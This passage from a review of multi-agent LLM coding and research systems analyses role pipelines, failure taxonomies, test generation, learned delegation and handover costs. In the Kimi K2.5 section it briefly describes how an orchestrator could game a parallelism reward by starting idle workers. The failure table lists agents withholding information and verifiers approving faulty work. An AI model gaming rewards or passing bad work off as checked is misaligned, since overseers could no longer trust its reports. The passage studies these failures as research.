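Hong and colleagues also tested MetaGPT with roles removed, on just two tasks. An engineer alone produced programs that didn't work at all. They scored 1.0 for executability, needed ten corrections and cost $0.92. Adding a product manager raised executability to 2.0, and then adding an architect raised it to 2.5. With all four roles, including the project manager, executability reached 4.0, with 2.5 corrections and a cost of $1.39.

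Each role also brings its own step, document and extra tokens, which weakens what looks like a strong case for roles. The experiment can't distinguish the benefit of having an architect from that of writing a design first, which a single agent could do. The lone engineer's result is also suspiciously bad for GPT-4 at a cost of 92 cents a program, perhaps because its instructions assumed a design that nobody had written.

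ChatDev's version of this experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the role descriptions, because Qian and colleagues deleted them from the prompts but kept the agents. Quality fell from 0.395 to 0.221, and the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. Stopping before the system test, where the agents see the results of running the program, lowered that share less, to 81%.

But these descriptions contained instructions as well as job titles, and a single agent could receive the same instructions. The programmer was told to prefer graphical interfaces, and wrote command-line programs without that instruction. The reviewer was told to be careful and detect bugs, and its comments became too general to act on when this was removed.

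### Where role pipelines break

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected traces, the full logs of what the agents wrote and did, from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT, ChatDev and AG2. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines. Expert annotators read 150 of them without a preset list of errors, named the failures they saw and grouped these into 14 kinds. They then labelled small batches independently, discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions of the failures.

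The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 94% of labels and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.88, which is the value the annotators reached. That is high, though people who hadn't worked out the definitions together would probably agree less.

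The dataset that accompanies *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* has more than 1,600 traces, too many to label by hand, so a language model labelled most of them. Its agreement with the human annotators was 0.77. Agreement was 0.79 on frameworks and benchmarks that were not used to build the list of failure types.

| Failure | What happens | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| *System design* | | *44.2%* |
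| Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | An agent doesn't recognize when to stop | 12.4% |
| Disobeying the task specification | The work breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| Loss of conversation history | An agent loses earlier context | 2.8% |
| Disobeying the role specification | An agent does another role's job | 1.5% |
| *Misalignment between agents* | | *32.3%* |
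| Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| Task derailment | The work drifts from its goal | 7.4% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent guesses at something unclear | 6.8% |
| Conversation reset | The dialogue starts again for no reason | 2.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards advice | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | An agent doesn't pass on what it has learned | 0.8% |
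| *Verification* | | *23.5%* |
| Incorrect verification | A check approves faulty work | 9.1% |
| No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the work properly | 8.2% |
| Premature termination | The team stops too early | 6.2% |

Agents rarely stepped outside their roles. But dividing the work didn't prevent many of the common failures, such as repeating a step or breaking a stated requirement, which could also happen to a single agent. Checks were often too shallow. For example, ChatDev produced a chess program that passed its review because it compiled, even though it didn't follow the rules of chess.

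Cemri and colleagues found that the frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, but they ran them on different benchmarks, so these figures can't be used to rank the frameworks. ChatDev wrote a correct program for only a third of the requests in ProgramDev, a set made for the study. On the same tasks, MetaGPT had far fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev but more verification failures. This roughly fits their designs, since ChatDev has separate phases for review and testing.

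Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair two of the systems, ChatDev and AG2. They first rewrote ChatDev's role prompts so that only senior agents could end a conversation, which raised its success on ProgramDev by 9.4 percentage points. They also replaced its one-way chain with a loop that ended only when the chief technology officer agent judged the reviews satisfactory, which raised success by 15.6 points over the original. ProgramDev has only about 30 tasks, so these gains amount to roughly three and five more programs, and ChatDev still failed on most tasks. On HumanEval, the better of these two repairs added about two points. For AG2 on school mathematics, a better prompt added about five points, while a new arrangement of three agents added between four and five points with GPT-4o and less than one with GPT-4.

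The table shows how often each failure occurs, but a common failure doesn't necessarily make a run fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list of failures to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect verification best distinguished the two groups. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. Better verification therefore looks like a promising fix, although runs can succeed despite incorrect verification.

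Some of the failures depend on how a framework stores its context. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), step repetition, lost history and conversation resets happen only when agents share a process, not when each keeps its own context. These three problems make up about a fifth of the failures in Cemri and colleagues' table. An agent's place in the chain can also affect its performance. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, the knowledge-base specialist did worst, partly because it often received what was left of a task after several handovers. Developers and testers were more reliable.

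A model that has to produce a structured document can have the right answer and still get the format wrong. *MASLab* (2025) examined the errors made by AgentVerse, a framework that recruits a team of agents for each task, when it ran on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the MATH benchmark, 57% of AgentVerse's errors were formatting errors.

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, found a similar effect in CrewAI, a role-based framework that can prompt the model to write a plan in a fixed format. Fixed-format planning lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 80% to 48% on 100 MATH problems, and the model failed to follow the format on 49% of them. Free-form planning lowered its accuracy only to 76%.

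Format errors can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, as Orogat and colleagues suggest they do, because GPT-4.1 never broke the format and still fell from 86% to 60%. The newest models they tested, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, never broke it either. Their accuracy barely changed, but the plan made them 2.5 to 15 times slower.

### Role descriptions with newer models

Role prompts are still standard. Rasheed and colleagues describe the typical coding system as a set of agents whose prompts define their roles, responsibilities and limits. Recent experiments suggest that the role titles themselves have little effect.

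Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, ran teams of three agents on competition mathematics and college science problems. In one version, the agents were prompted to act as planner, executor and reviewer. In the other, all three received the same short prompt, which told each agent that it was one of three solving the problem together. Both versions had the same order of turns and the same limit on model calls.

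Deleting the roles ended the division of labour. On the mathematics problems, all three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds with roles, and in at least 85% without them. But the team's first submitted answer was about as accurate without roles for Gemma-4 and Llama-3.3, and five points more accurate for GPT-OSS-120B.

Assigning roles made the team worse at correcting a wrong first answer. An outside evaluator that had the correct answer marked each submission and gave a hint if it was wrong, but the team could submit only when its third agent, the reviewer, approved, and the reviewer often refused. With Gemma-4 on the mathematics problems, the team with roles eventually corrected 22% of its wrong first answers, while the team without roles corrected 61%. Their final accuracies were 84.6% and 92.1%. When Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts but submitted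 an answer in every round, on a subset of 400 problems, the share of wrong first answers corrected rose from 20% to 61%. The reviewer's veto was therefore probably the main reason the team with roles corrected fewer answers.

Few real projects have an evaluator that already knows the answer. A strict reviewer could be worth having if each submission takes substantial resources or the feedback is unreliable. Software falls between these cases because tests are fairly reliable but can miss faults. Yang and colleagues didn't test their teams on code.

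They also tried to enforce the roles through message formats, much as MetaGPT does. The planner couldn't give a final answer because its format had no field for one. Between 8% and 17% of these runs never finished, because the model kept producing invalid messages, and overall accuracy didn't improve.

The instructions in a role prompt matter more than the job title. Orogat and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, several data-science tasks under different job titles. On a set of Yelp data, its $F_1$ score was about 42 both with no title and with each of four titles (data scientist, researcher, data analyst and engineer). Adding detailed instructions from an expert raised the score to 96 with no title and 100 with any of the four. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and found only small overall differences. The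 roles made answers sound more expert and better structured, but harder to read.

*PublicAgent* (2025) describes a system for analysing public data, with separate agents that clarify the question, find the data, analyse it and write the report. Across five models, versions without the analysis agent lost 76% to 100% of pairwise comparisons with the full system, and versions without the data-finding agent lost 79.5% to 98%. These versions removed whole agents and left their work to the orchestrator. The result therefore supports giving analysis its own step and instructions, but not necessarily a specialist agent, since a single agent could have both.

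## Separate agents for planning, coding and testing

Some coding systems use separate agents to plan, write the program and write tests. An ordinary script then runs the program against the tests. If a test fails, the script sends the error message to the coding agent, which tries again until every test passes or it reaches a retry limit. The tests in these systems can come from an agent that has never seen the program, whereas MetaGPT's engineer ran its code against tests it had written itself.

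Rasheed and colleagues cite AgentCoder and MapCoder as examples of multi-agent coding frameworks. Both scored far higher than a single call to the same model, but one agent that tests its own code gets much of the same gain. The frameworks' designers disagree about whether a language model should write the tests.

### AgentCoder

*AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a programmer, a test designer and a test executor. The programmer also does the planning, since its prompt asks it to restate the problem, choose an algorithm and write pseudocode before writing the code. The test designer receives the task description but not the program, and writes basic tests, tests for edge cases such as an empty list, and tests with very large inputs. The executor is a Python script, so by Kim and colleagues' definition AgentCoder has two agents. When a test fails, the programmer revises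 the code, for up to five rounds.

AgentCoder raised GPT-3.5's score from 57.3% to 79.9% on HumanEval and from 52.2% to 89.9% on MBPP, compared with using the model alone. It raised GPT-4's score from 67.6% to 96.3% on HumanEval and from 68.3% to 91.8% on MBPP. The percentages in brackets in the paper are relative changes, so the "42.5%" for GPT-4 on HumanEval is a gain of 28.7 percentage points.

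AgentCoder's baselines look too low. Huang and colleagues list GPT-4 Turbo alone at 57.9% on HumanEval, while the MapCoder paper reports 80.1% for the same version of the model. AgentCoder scored 89.6% with GPT-4 Turbo, a gain of about 32 points over the first figure and under 10 over the second.

The ablations, all with GPT-3.5, are more informative:

| Version | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
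| Programmer alone | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Programmer reads generated tests, but nothing runs | 64.0% | 62.3% |
| Script runs only the examples in the task description | 64.6% | 69.3% |
| One agent writes the code and then the tests | 71.3% | 79.4% |
| Full AgentCoder, one round | 74.4% | 84.1% |
| Full AgentCoder, five rounds | 79.9% | 89.9% |

On HumanEval, generating tests and running the code against them adds 19 points, most of them in the first round. Generating tests without running them adds three points, and running the code against only the examples in the description adds less than four. The MBPP results are harder to interpret because the descriptions include two or three tests, which may also be used for scoring.

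Huang and colleagues report that their agents used 56,900 tokens for HumanEval and 66,300 for MBPP, less than half of MetaGPT's 138,200 and 206,500. These figures count only the tokens the agents write, not those they read. It isn't clear whether the figures are for one task or a whole benchmark, and Huang and colleagues give no figure for GPT-4 alone.

### MapCoder

Islam, Ali and Parvez (2024), in *MapCoder*, designed their system for competition programming, where the hard part is often finding the right algorithm. It has four agents, and all of them call a model:

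1. The retrieval agent recalls $k$ similar problems with their solutions. It has no database to search, so the model writes these examples itself.
2. The planning agent writes one plan per example and gives each plan a confidence score.
3. The coding agent turns the highest-scoring plan into a program, which a script runs on the sample inputs and outputs in the problem statement.
4. If the program fails, the debugging agent repairs it up to $t$ times, with the plan in front of it. After that, the coding agent moves on to the next plan.

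Islam and colleagues set $k=t=5$ for HumanEval and $k=t=3$ for the other benchmarks. MapCoder can therefore try up to 30 programs on a HumanEval problem (five plans, each with one first draft and five repairs) and up to 12 on a problem from the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Problems | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT with MapCoder | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with MapCoder | Tokens with GPT-4, relative to one call |
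|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 48.1% | 80.5% | 80.1% | 93.9% | 30 times |
| MBPP | 397 | 49.8% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 83.1% | 9 times |
| APPS | 150 | 8.0% | 11.3% | 12.7% | 22.0% | 39 times |
| xCodeEval | 106 | 17.9% | 27.4% | 32.1% | 45.3% | 28 times |
| CodeContests | 156 | 5.5% | 12.7% | 12.1% | 28.5% | 35 times |

The last three benchmarks are sets of competition problems. With GPT-4, the gain on CodeContests is 16 points, or nearly four standard errors. The gains on APPS and xCodeEval are each about two standard errors.

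The large HumanEval gain for ChatGPT is doubtful. The same paper reports that ChatGPT scored 66.5% on EvalPlus, which has the same problems with more tests. The same programs can't score higher on stricter tests, so the 48.1% HumanEval baseline must come from a weaker set-up. On EvalPlus, MapCoder gained 4.8 points with ChatGPT and 1.8 points, about three problems, with GPT-4.

MapCoder also used far more computation than its baseline. On CodeContests, GPT-4 needed 19 calls and 38,700 tokens per problem with MapCoder, compared with one call and 1,110 tokens without it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, says such comparisons should also account for runs of a compiler or test suite. Islam and colleagues partly address the difference in computation by reporting results for five independent attempts per problem. With GPT-4, at least one of the five programs was correct for 18.8% of CodeContests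 problems, so MapCoder's 28.5% is higher than five attempts could achieve even if the correct program were always selected. With ChatGPT, five attempts reached 11.2% and MapCoder 12.7%, a difference of about two problems. Matching MapCoder's token use would allow about 35 attempts with GPT-4 and 44 with ChatGPT.

In the ablation, removing the debugging agent lowered ChatGPT's HumanEval score the most, from 80% to 66%, compared with 70% without planning and 76% without retrieval. Every score in that ablation is a multiple of 2%, which HumanEval's full set of 164 problems can't produce, so it probably used about 50 problems, too few to rank the agents. A separate experiment on the full set gives better evidence that repair matters. With five plans, the score was 65.9% with no repairs, 79.9% with up to three and 80.5% with up to five. Using five plans instead of three added at most about three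 points.

MapCoder has no test-writing agent because Islam and colleagues consider tests as hard to write as code. They cite Reflexion, an earlier method in which a model writes tests and reflects on the failures. With GPT-4, Reflexion scored about three points below a direct prompt on MBPP, and they attribute 15% of its failures on MBPP and 8% on HumanEval to incorrect tests. They also cite a 26.3% drop on HumanEval when ChatGPT replaces GPT-4 in Reflexion, but that is poor evidence against generated tests because ChatGPT is also worse at writing code.

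### What a test filter can achieve

Whether generated tests help depends on how often they make each of two mistakes: rejecting a correct program and accepting a wrong one. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's programs is correct. The tests pass a correct program with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. Then a share $pa$ of all programs is correct and passes, while a share $(1-p)b$ is wrong and passes anyway. Among the programs that pass, the share that is correct is

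$$q=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

If $p=0.6$, $a=0.95$ and $b=0.2$, then out of 100 programs, 57 correct ones and eight wrong ones pass, so $q=57/65$, or about 88%. If the tester shares the coder's misunderstanding of the task, many wrong programs do exactly what the tests expect, so $b$ might rise to 0.6. The same 57 correct programs then pass along with 24 wrong ones, and $q$ falls to about 70%.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

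$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{a}{b}.$$

So only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ determines how strongly a pass indicates that the program is correct. If they are equal, the tests provide no information. Whatever the ratio, a low $a$ sends correct programs back for repairs they don't need, and a repair can break them.

If each retry replaces a failed program with one of the same quality, the formula also implies that accuracy approaches $q$ as retries increase but never exceeds it. In the first example, 35% of programs fail the tests, so after three attempts only about 4% of tasks still have no passing program, and more retries would hardly raise accuracy. An error message may, however, make the next attempt better than the last, which raises $p$.

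### Why the tester doesn't see the code

An agent that has just written a program that ignores empty lists may well write tests that ignore them too, which is one reason Huang and colleagues give for separating the two jobs. They counted a test as correct if the benchmark's own correct solution passed it. With GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, 87.8% of the separate test designer's tests were correct, against 61.0% when one agent wrote the code and then the tests. On MBPP, the figures were 89.9% and 51.8%. The separate designer's tests also ran 87.5% of the lines in the correct solution on HumanEval, against 72.5% for the single agent's tests.

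Two copies of one model can misread a task in the same way even when they work in separate contexts, as AgentCoder's own worked example seems to show. The task is to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer to each other than a given threshold. The programmer's code accepts a distance "less than or equal to" the threshold. The test designer, without seeing that code, wrote one test that requires `True` for the list 1.0, 2.5, 3.5, 5.0 with a threshold of 1.0, although the closest pair is exactly 1.0 apart, and another that requires `True` for three equal numbers with a threshold of 0. If the task is read literally, both answers should be `False`. The faulty program therefore passes two tests that a correct program would fail.

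Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, followed this up with 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models wrote tests from the task description, a program, or both. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one model had got wrong. On MBPP, 71.9% of tests written from the description alone were correct, and adding a wrong program to the prompt reduced this to 46.3%.

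Their results also give rough values for $a$ and $b$. A correct program passes a set of tests only if every test is right, which is why $a$ is much lower here than the 0.95 assumed above. The table applies the formula with $p=0.6$. For the tester that sees only the description, $b$ is an upper limit, because the published detection rates ignore incorrect tests, some of which a wrong program may also fail.

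| Benchmark | Sees only the description: $a$ | $b$, at most | $q$, at least | Sees only the program: $a$ | $b$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.52 | 0.19 | 81% | 0.33 | 0.29 | 63% |
| MBPP | 0.57 | 0.33 | 72% | 0.44 | 0.28 | 70% |
| APPS | 0.36 | 0.41 | 57% | 0.26 | 0.32 | 55% |

On HumanEval, passing the tests is much stronger evidence that a program is correct if the tester hasn't seen the program. The advantage of hiding it could be small on the other two sets. On APPS, a tester that saw only the program would do harm, because $q$ is below 60%, the share of programs that were correct to begin with.

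Almost all of GPT-4's incorrect tests on HumanEval (99.3% of those written from the description) had a valid input but the wrong expected output. A model must work out the answer for at least one input to write a correct test, so a tester is likely to fail on the problems that the coder finds hard. This supports Islam and colleagues' decision to rely on the samples in the problem statement. The case for a separate tester is also a little weaker because wrong code misled the models only about half as much when they had written it themselves.

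### One agent that tests its own code

AgentCoder's ablation includes a single agent that writes both the code and the tests. This agent achieved 10 of the 19 points that the full team gained on HumanEval, and 31 of the 42 it gained on MBPP. The gap between them on HumanEval is 14 problems, slightly under two standard errors. The 10.5-point gap on MBPP is too large to be chance, but it could be due to the test designer's more detailed instructions.

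A better single agent scores nearly as well as AgentCoder on both benchmarks. CodeCoT, an earlier method from the same first author, has one agent write code and tests together. According to the AgentCoder paper, it scored 79.3% on HumanEval and 89.5% on MBPP with GPT-3.5. AgentCoder scored 0.6 points higher on HumanEval, a difference of one problem, and 0.4 points higher on MBPP.

AgentCoder pulls ahead on versions of these benchmarks with more tests, by 8 points on HumanEval-ET and 26 on MBPP-ET. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the test designer's thoroughness. The MBPP-ET result is strange, though, because AgentCoder with GPT-4 scored 91.8% on both MBPP and MBPP-ET, while CodeCoT's score dropped 26 points with the extra tests and that of MapCoder with GPT-4 dropped 25. AgentCoder's generated tests would have had to catch nearly every fault that the extra tests check for, even though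 about one in ten of the generated tests was wrong.

For repairs to real code bases, even an agent's own tests seem to add little. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied single agents with a command line on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files on 83.6% of tasks and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them on 2.4% and solved 71.8%. The researchers then changed the instructions for four models:

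| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks solved is statistically significant. For Kimi, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2, so writing new tests may still add a few points. Under either instruction, the agents could run the project's existing tests and try short commands. The experiment therefore measures the value of writing new test files when a project already has tests, and gives little evidence about the value of running code. In the new test files, the agents printed values to inspect far more often than they wrote automatic checks.

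### Role-split pipelines on larger programs

Developers continue to build pipelines with more roles. *AgentForge* (2026) has five agents, which produce a plan, a code change, tests, repairs and a review. But the public rankings show no clear advantage for this design. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) found that no single architecture prevails and that some developers switched designs between entries. The company nFactorial, for example, submitted four systems with four different architectures. The second had separate agents to locate the fault, fix it and edit the code.

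Yin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks*, tested seven frameworks on writing software, finding security flaws and repairing programs from SWE-bench Lite. The two they classed as multi-agent did worse than the single-agent ones on all three tasks, and specialized tools helped more than additional agents. One of the two, AgentOrchestra, went through the longest sequences of corrections and was the most expensive at writing software. Because the frameworks had different tools, this comparison can't show how the same system would perform with its roles merged.

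*Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed that difference by comparing three systems built on the same tools: a single agent, a developer with a tester, and a designer with a developer and a tester. Each system had to write a whole Python package from a requirements document, for 50 real projects. The best systems met about half of the requirements. The choice of architecture mattered a great deal, since a good division of the work made the problem easier and a poor one severely reduced performance.

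Most failures in Zeng and colleagues' study came from requirements that the agents had left out and not checked for, rather than from code that did the wrong thing. A tester could catch such omissions by working through the requirements document, but would miss them if it tested only what the developer had built.

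## Splitting a long task and handing over the parts

An orchestrator can divide a job into pieces of the same kind, such as ten documents to read or a hundred calculations to do in order. Each agent works with a shorter context but depends on what the others pass on. A single agent outperformed a team with the same thinking budget on short questions that require several facts, but a chain of fresh agents did better than one agent on a long bookkeeping task.

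### Planner, workers and aggregator

In the usual arrangement, a planner writes the subtasks, workers solve them, and an aggregator combines the results. For the question "How many people live in the city where the inventor of dynamite was born?", the planner might write three subtasks: name the inventor, find his birthplace, and find its population. The workers have to go in order, because the second can't look up the birthplace until the first returns "Alfred Nobel". The aggregator then uses their three short messages to write the answer. If the question is instead which of five companies spent the most on research last year, five workers can each look up one company at the same time.

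Working in parallel saves time, though not necessarily work. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, measures the time in "critical steps":

$$\text{CriticalSteps}=\sum_{t}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right),$$

where $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$ and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ the number that worker $i$ takes. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three workers, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. That makes 53 steps of work but only 31 critical steps. Dividing the longest job between two workers would reduce the critical steps to 16, while dividing either of the others would save nothing.

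### Who decides on the split

In MetaGPT, the programmer fixed the split in advance. A prompted model can also write the subtasks itself, as in Claude Research, Anthropic's tool for answering research questions. Its prompt still specified how many agents to start and roles such as searching and adding citations, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). The system did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test, but used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI expected training to replace such prompts, much as it had replaced the instruction to "think step by step".

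Moonshot did this with Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. It trained the model to delegate by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour that earns rewards more likely. Only the orchestrator learns. The workers run on fixed earlier versions of the model, because a correct final answer doesn't show that every worker did well, and a wrong one doesn't show that they all failed. The reward is

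$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the result of the whole task. If trained on that term alone, the orchestrator can learn to do all the work itself, so $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards it for starting workers. It could then earn that reward by starting dozens of workers with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that workers complete. Moonshot reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, which leaves only $r_{\text{perf}}$.

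The trained system, Agent Swarm, scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, compared with 60.6% for one K2.5 agent. But a single agent that discarded its history when its context filled up scored 74.9%, so managing one agent's context better gained about 14 of the 18 points without delegation. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts from different sources, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%. It also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than one agent, with the largest speedup at the highest target scores.

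Moonshot tested the swarm on search, bulk downloading, reading large sets of documents and writing very long texts. These jobs divide easily, and a single agent would struggle to finish the training tasks within its step limit, so the results do not show whether learned delegation helps with mathematics or code. The launch post on Kimi's website gave a limit of 100 workers and 1,500 tool calls. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* lists 300 workers and more than 4,000 calls for K2.6, released in April 2026.

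### The argument against splitting

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a team can't beat an ideal single agent that has the same information. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in the single agent's context, and $M$ the messages that a team would pass on. The messages are computed from the context, so a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, gives

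$$I(Y;M)\le I(Y;C).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarizes.

The same holds for errors. Let $P_e(X)$ be the lowest error rate that any method could achieve when it sees only $X$. Then $P_e(C)\le P_e(M)$, because anyone with the full context $C$ can write the messages $M$ themselves and answer from those as the aggregator would. They can therefore always match the team, and may do better by using what the messages leave out. In the dynamite example, the third worker might report "about a million" without mentioning whether its source meant the city or the whole metropolitan area. The aggregator can't tell which, but a single agent can check the source.

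Two assumptions behind this argument often fail in practice. One is that the single agent uses its context perfectly. $P_e$ describes the best possible method, but a real model may overlook a fact in a long context that it would have used in a short message. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this, and predict that teams will become competitive as a single agent's use of its context gets worse.

The other assumption is that the messages contain nothing from outside $C$. If workers search the web and open documents that the single agent would never have opened, their messages are no longer computed from its context. A fair comparison would give the single agent the same tools and enough time and context to read as much as the whole team.

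### The equal-token test

Tran and Kiela tested their argument on questions that require chaining several facts, from the FRAMES dataset and the four-step part of MuSiQue. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. Teams that split the question divided this limit equally among their workers. In the debating team, two agents each answered the whole question and criticized each other's answer before an aggregator decided.

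The table shows average accuracy across the four models and two sets of questions.

| Maximum thinking tokens | One agent | Split into ordered steps | Split into parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 42.0% |
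| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, none of the systems could reason usefully. From 500 tokens up, the single agent was ahead, even though the teams used more of their token budget. With the largest budgets, debate came within a point of the single agent, while both kinds of splitting stayed about three or four points behind. This fits the argument, because debating agents see the whole question and don't depend on another agent's summary of part of it.

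The loss varied a lot. With 1,000 tokens, splitting into ordered steps lowered the DeepSeek model's score on MuSiQue by almost nine points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on FRAMES by one point.

Tran and Kiela also compared answers question by question, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue with 1,000 tokens. Only the single agent was right on 124 questions and only the ordered team on 72, a gap too large to be chance. In 23 of the 124, the team's reasoning had included the correct answer, but its final answer did not. In the other 101, the correct answer never appeared, so most of the team's losses came from pursuing the wrong lines of reasoning. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent. This sometimes led it to answers the single agent missed, but more often led it away from the question.

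These questions are short, so they come close to the conditions under which the argument should hold. In tests with Qwen3-30B, Tran and Kiela damaged the context to see what happens when it is harder to use. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead. At 70%, the team was clearly better, and masking tokens had a similar effect. But when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. This last test probably comes closest to a long working session, where an agent's context fills with material it no longer needs.

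### When a fresh context is worth a handover

Random tokens are a poor model of an agent's own history. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) treats the decline in accuracy as a function of how much history the agent has accumulated, and compares it with the drawbacks of handing over.

Let $\varepsilon(c)$ be the chance that a step fails when the context holds $c$ tokens. Anchan and Sen define the cost of the step as $g(c)=-\ln(1-\varepsilon(c))$, which is almost equal to $\varepsilon(c)$ when failure rates are small and can be added across steps. If every step has to be right and the steps fail independently, a task with total cost $G$ succeeds with probability $e^{-G}$.

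Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task description takes 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. The cost of a step rises in a straight line:

$$g(c)=0.002+0.000005\,c.$$

At step $t$ a single agent has $1{,}000+400t$ tokens in context, so the step costs $0.007+0.002t$. The chance that a step fails is about 1% at step 1, 5% at step 22 and 19% at step 100.

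Now suppose that a fresh agent handles each transaction, starting from a 300-token summary by the agent before it. Its context always holds $1{,}000+300+400=1{,}700$ tokens, which costs 0.0105. Each handover costs another 0.02 for whatever the summary leaves out or gets wrong, making 0.0305 per step. The first agent needs no summary, so its step costs the same in both systems. Over $L$ steps, splitting therefore lowers the total cost by

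$$D(L)=\sum_{t=2}^{L}\left[(0.007+0.002t)-0.0305\right]=0.001\,(L-1)(L-21.5).$$

The chain's net saving is negative up to 21 steps and positive from 22. A single agent's steps become more expensive than a fresh agent's at step 12, but the chain needs another ten steps to make up for its losses on the early handovers.

Handing over after every transaction is wasteful, though. If $\lambda$ is the slope of the cost line, $k$ the number of tokens each step adds and $h$ the cost of a handover, the best number of steps per agent on a long task is about

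$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{0.002}}\approx 4.5.$$

The table gives the chance of completing the whole ledger correctly, assuming that a handover costs the same however many steps an agent does.

| Transactions | One agent | One step per agent | Five steps per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
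| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

If a longer context did not hurt performance, a fresh context would have no advantage and every handover would only do harm. A single agent would do at least as well at any task length, which is Tran and Kiela's conclusion. In this model, a single agent that replaces its history with a summary also counts as splitting the task, because the benefit comes from the fresh context rather than from the second agent. That would explain why a single K2.5 agent gained so much on BrowseComp just from discarding its history.

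### Measuring both costs

The numbers in the ledger example are invented, so Anchan and Sen ran a real version with GPT-OSS-20B. Their ledgers contain deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees, holds on money, releases of earlier holds and reversals of earlier transactions. A release or reversal identifies the earlier entry only by a code, so the agent has to find the amount in its context or in a handover note.

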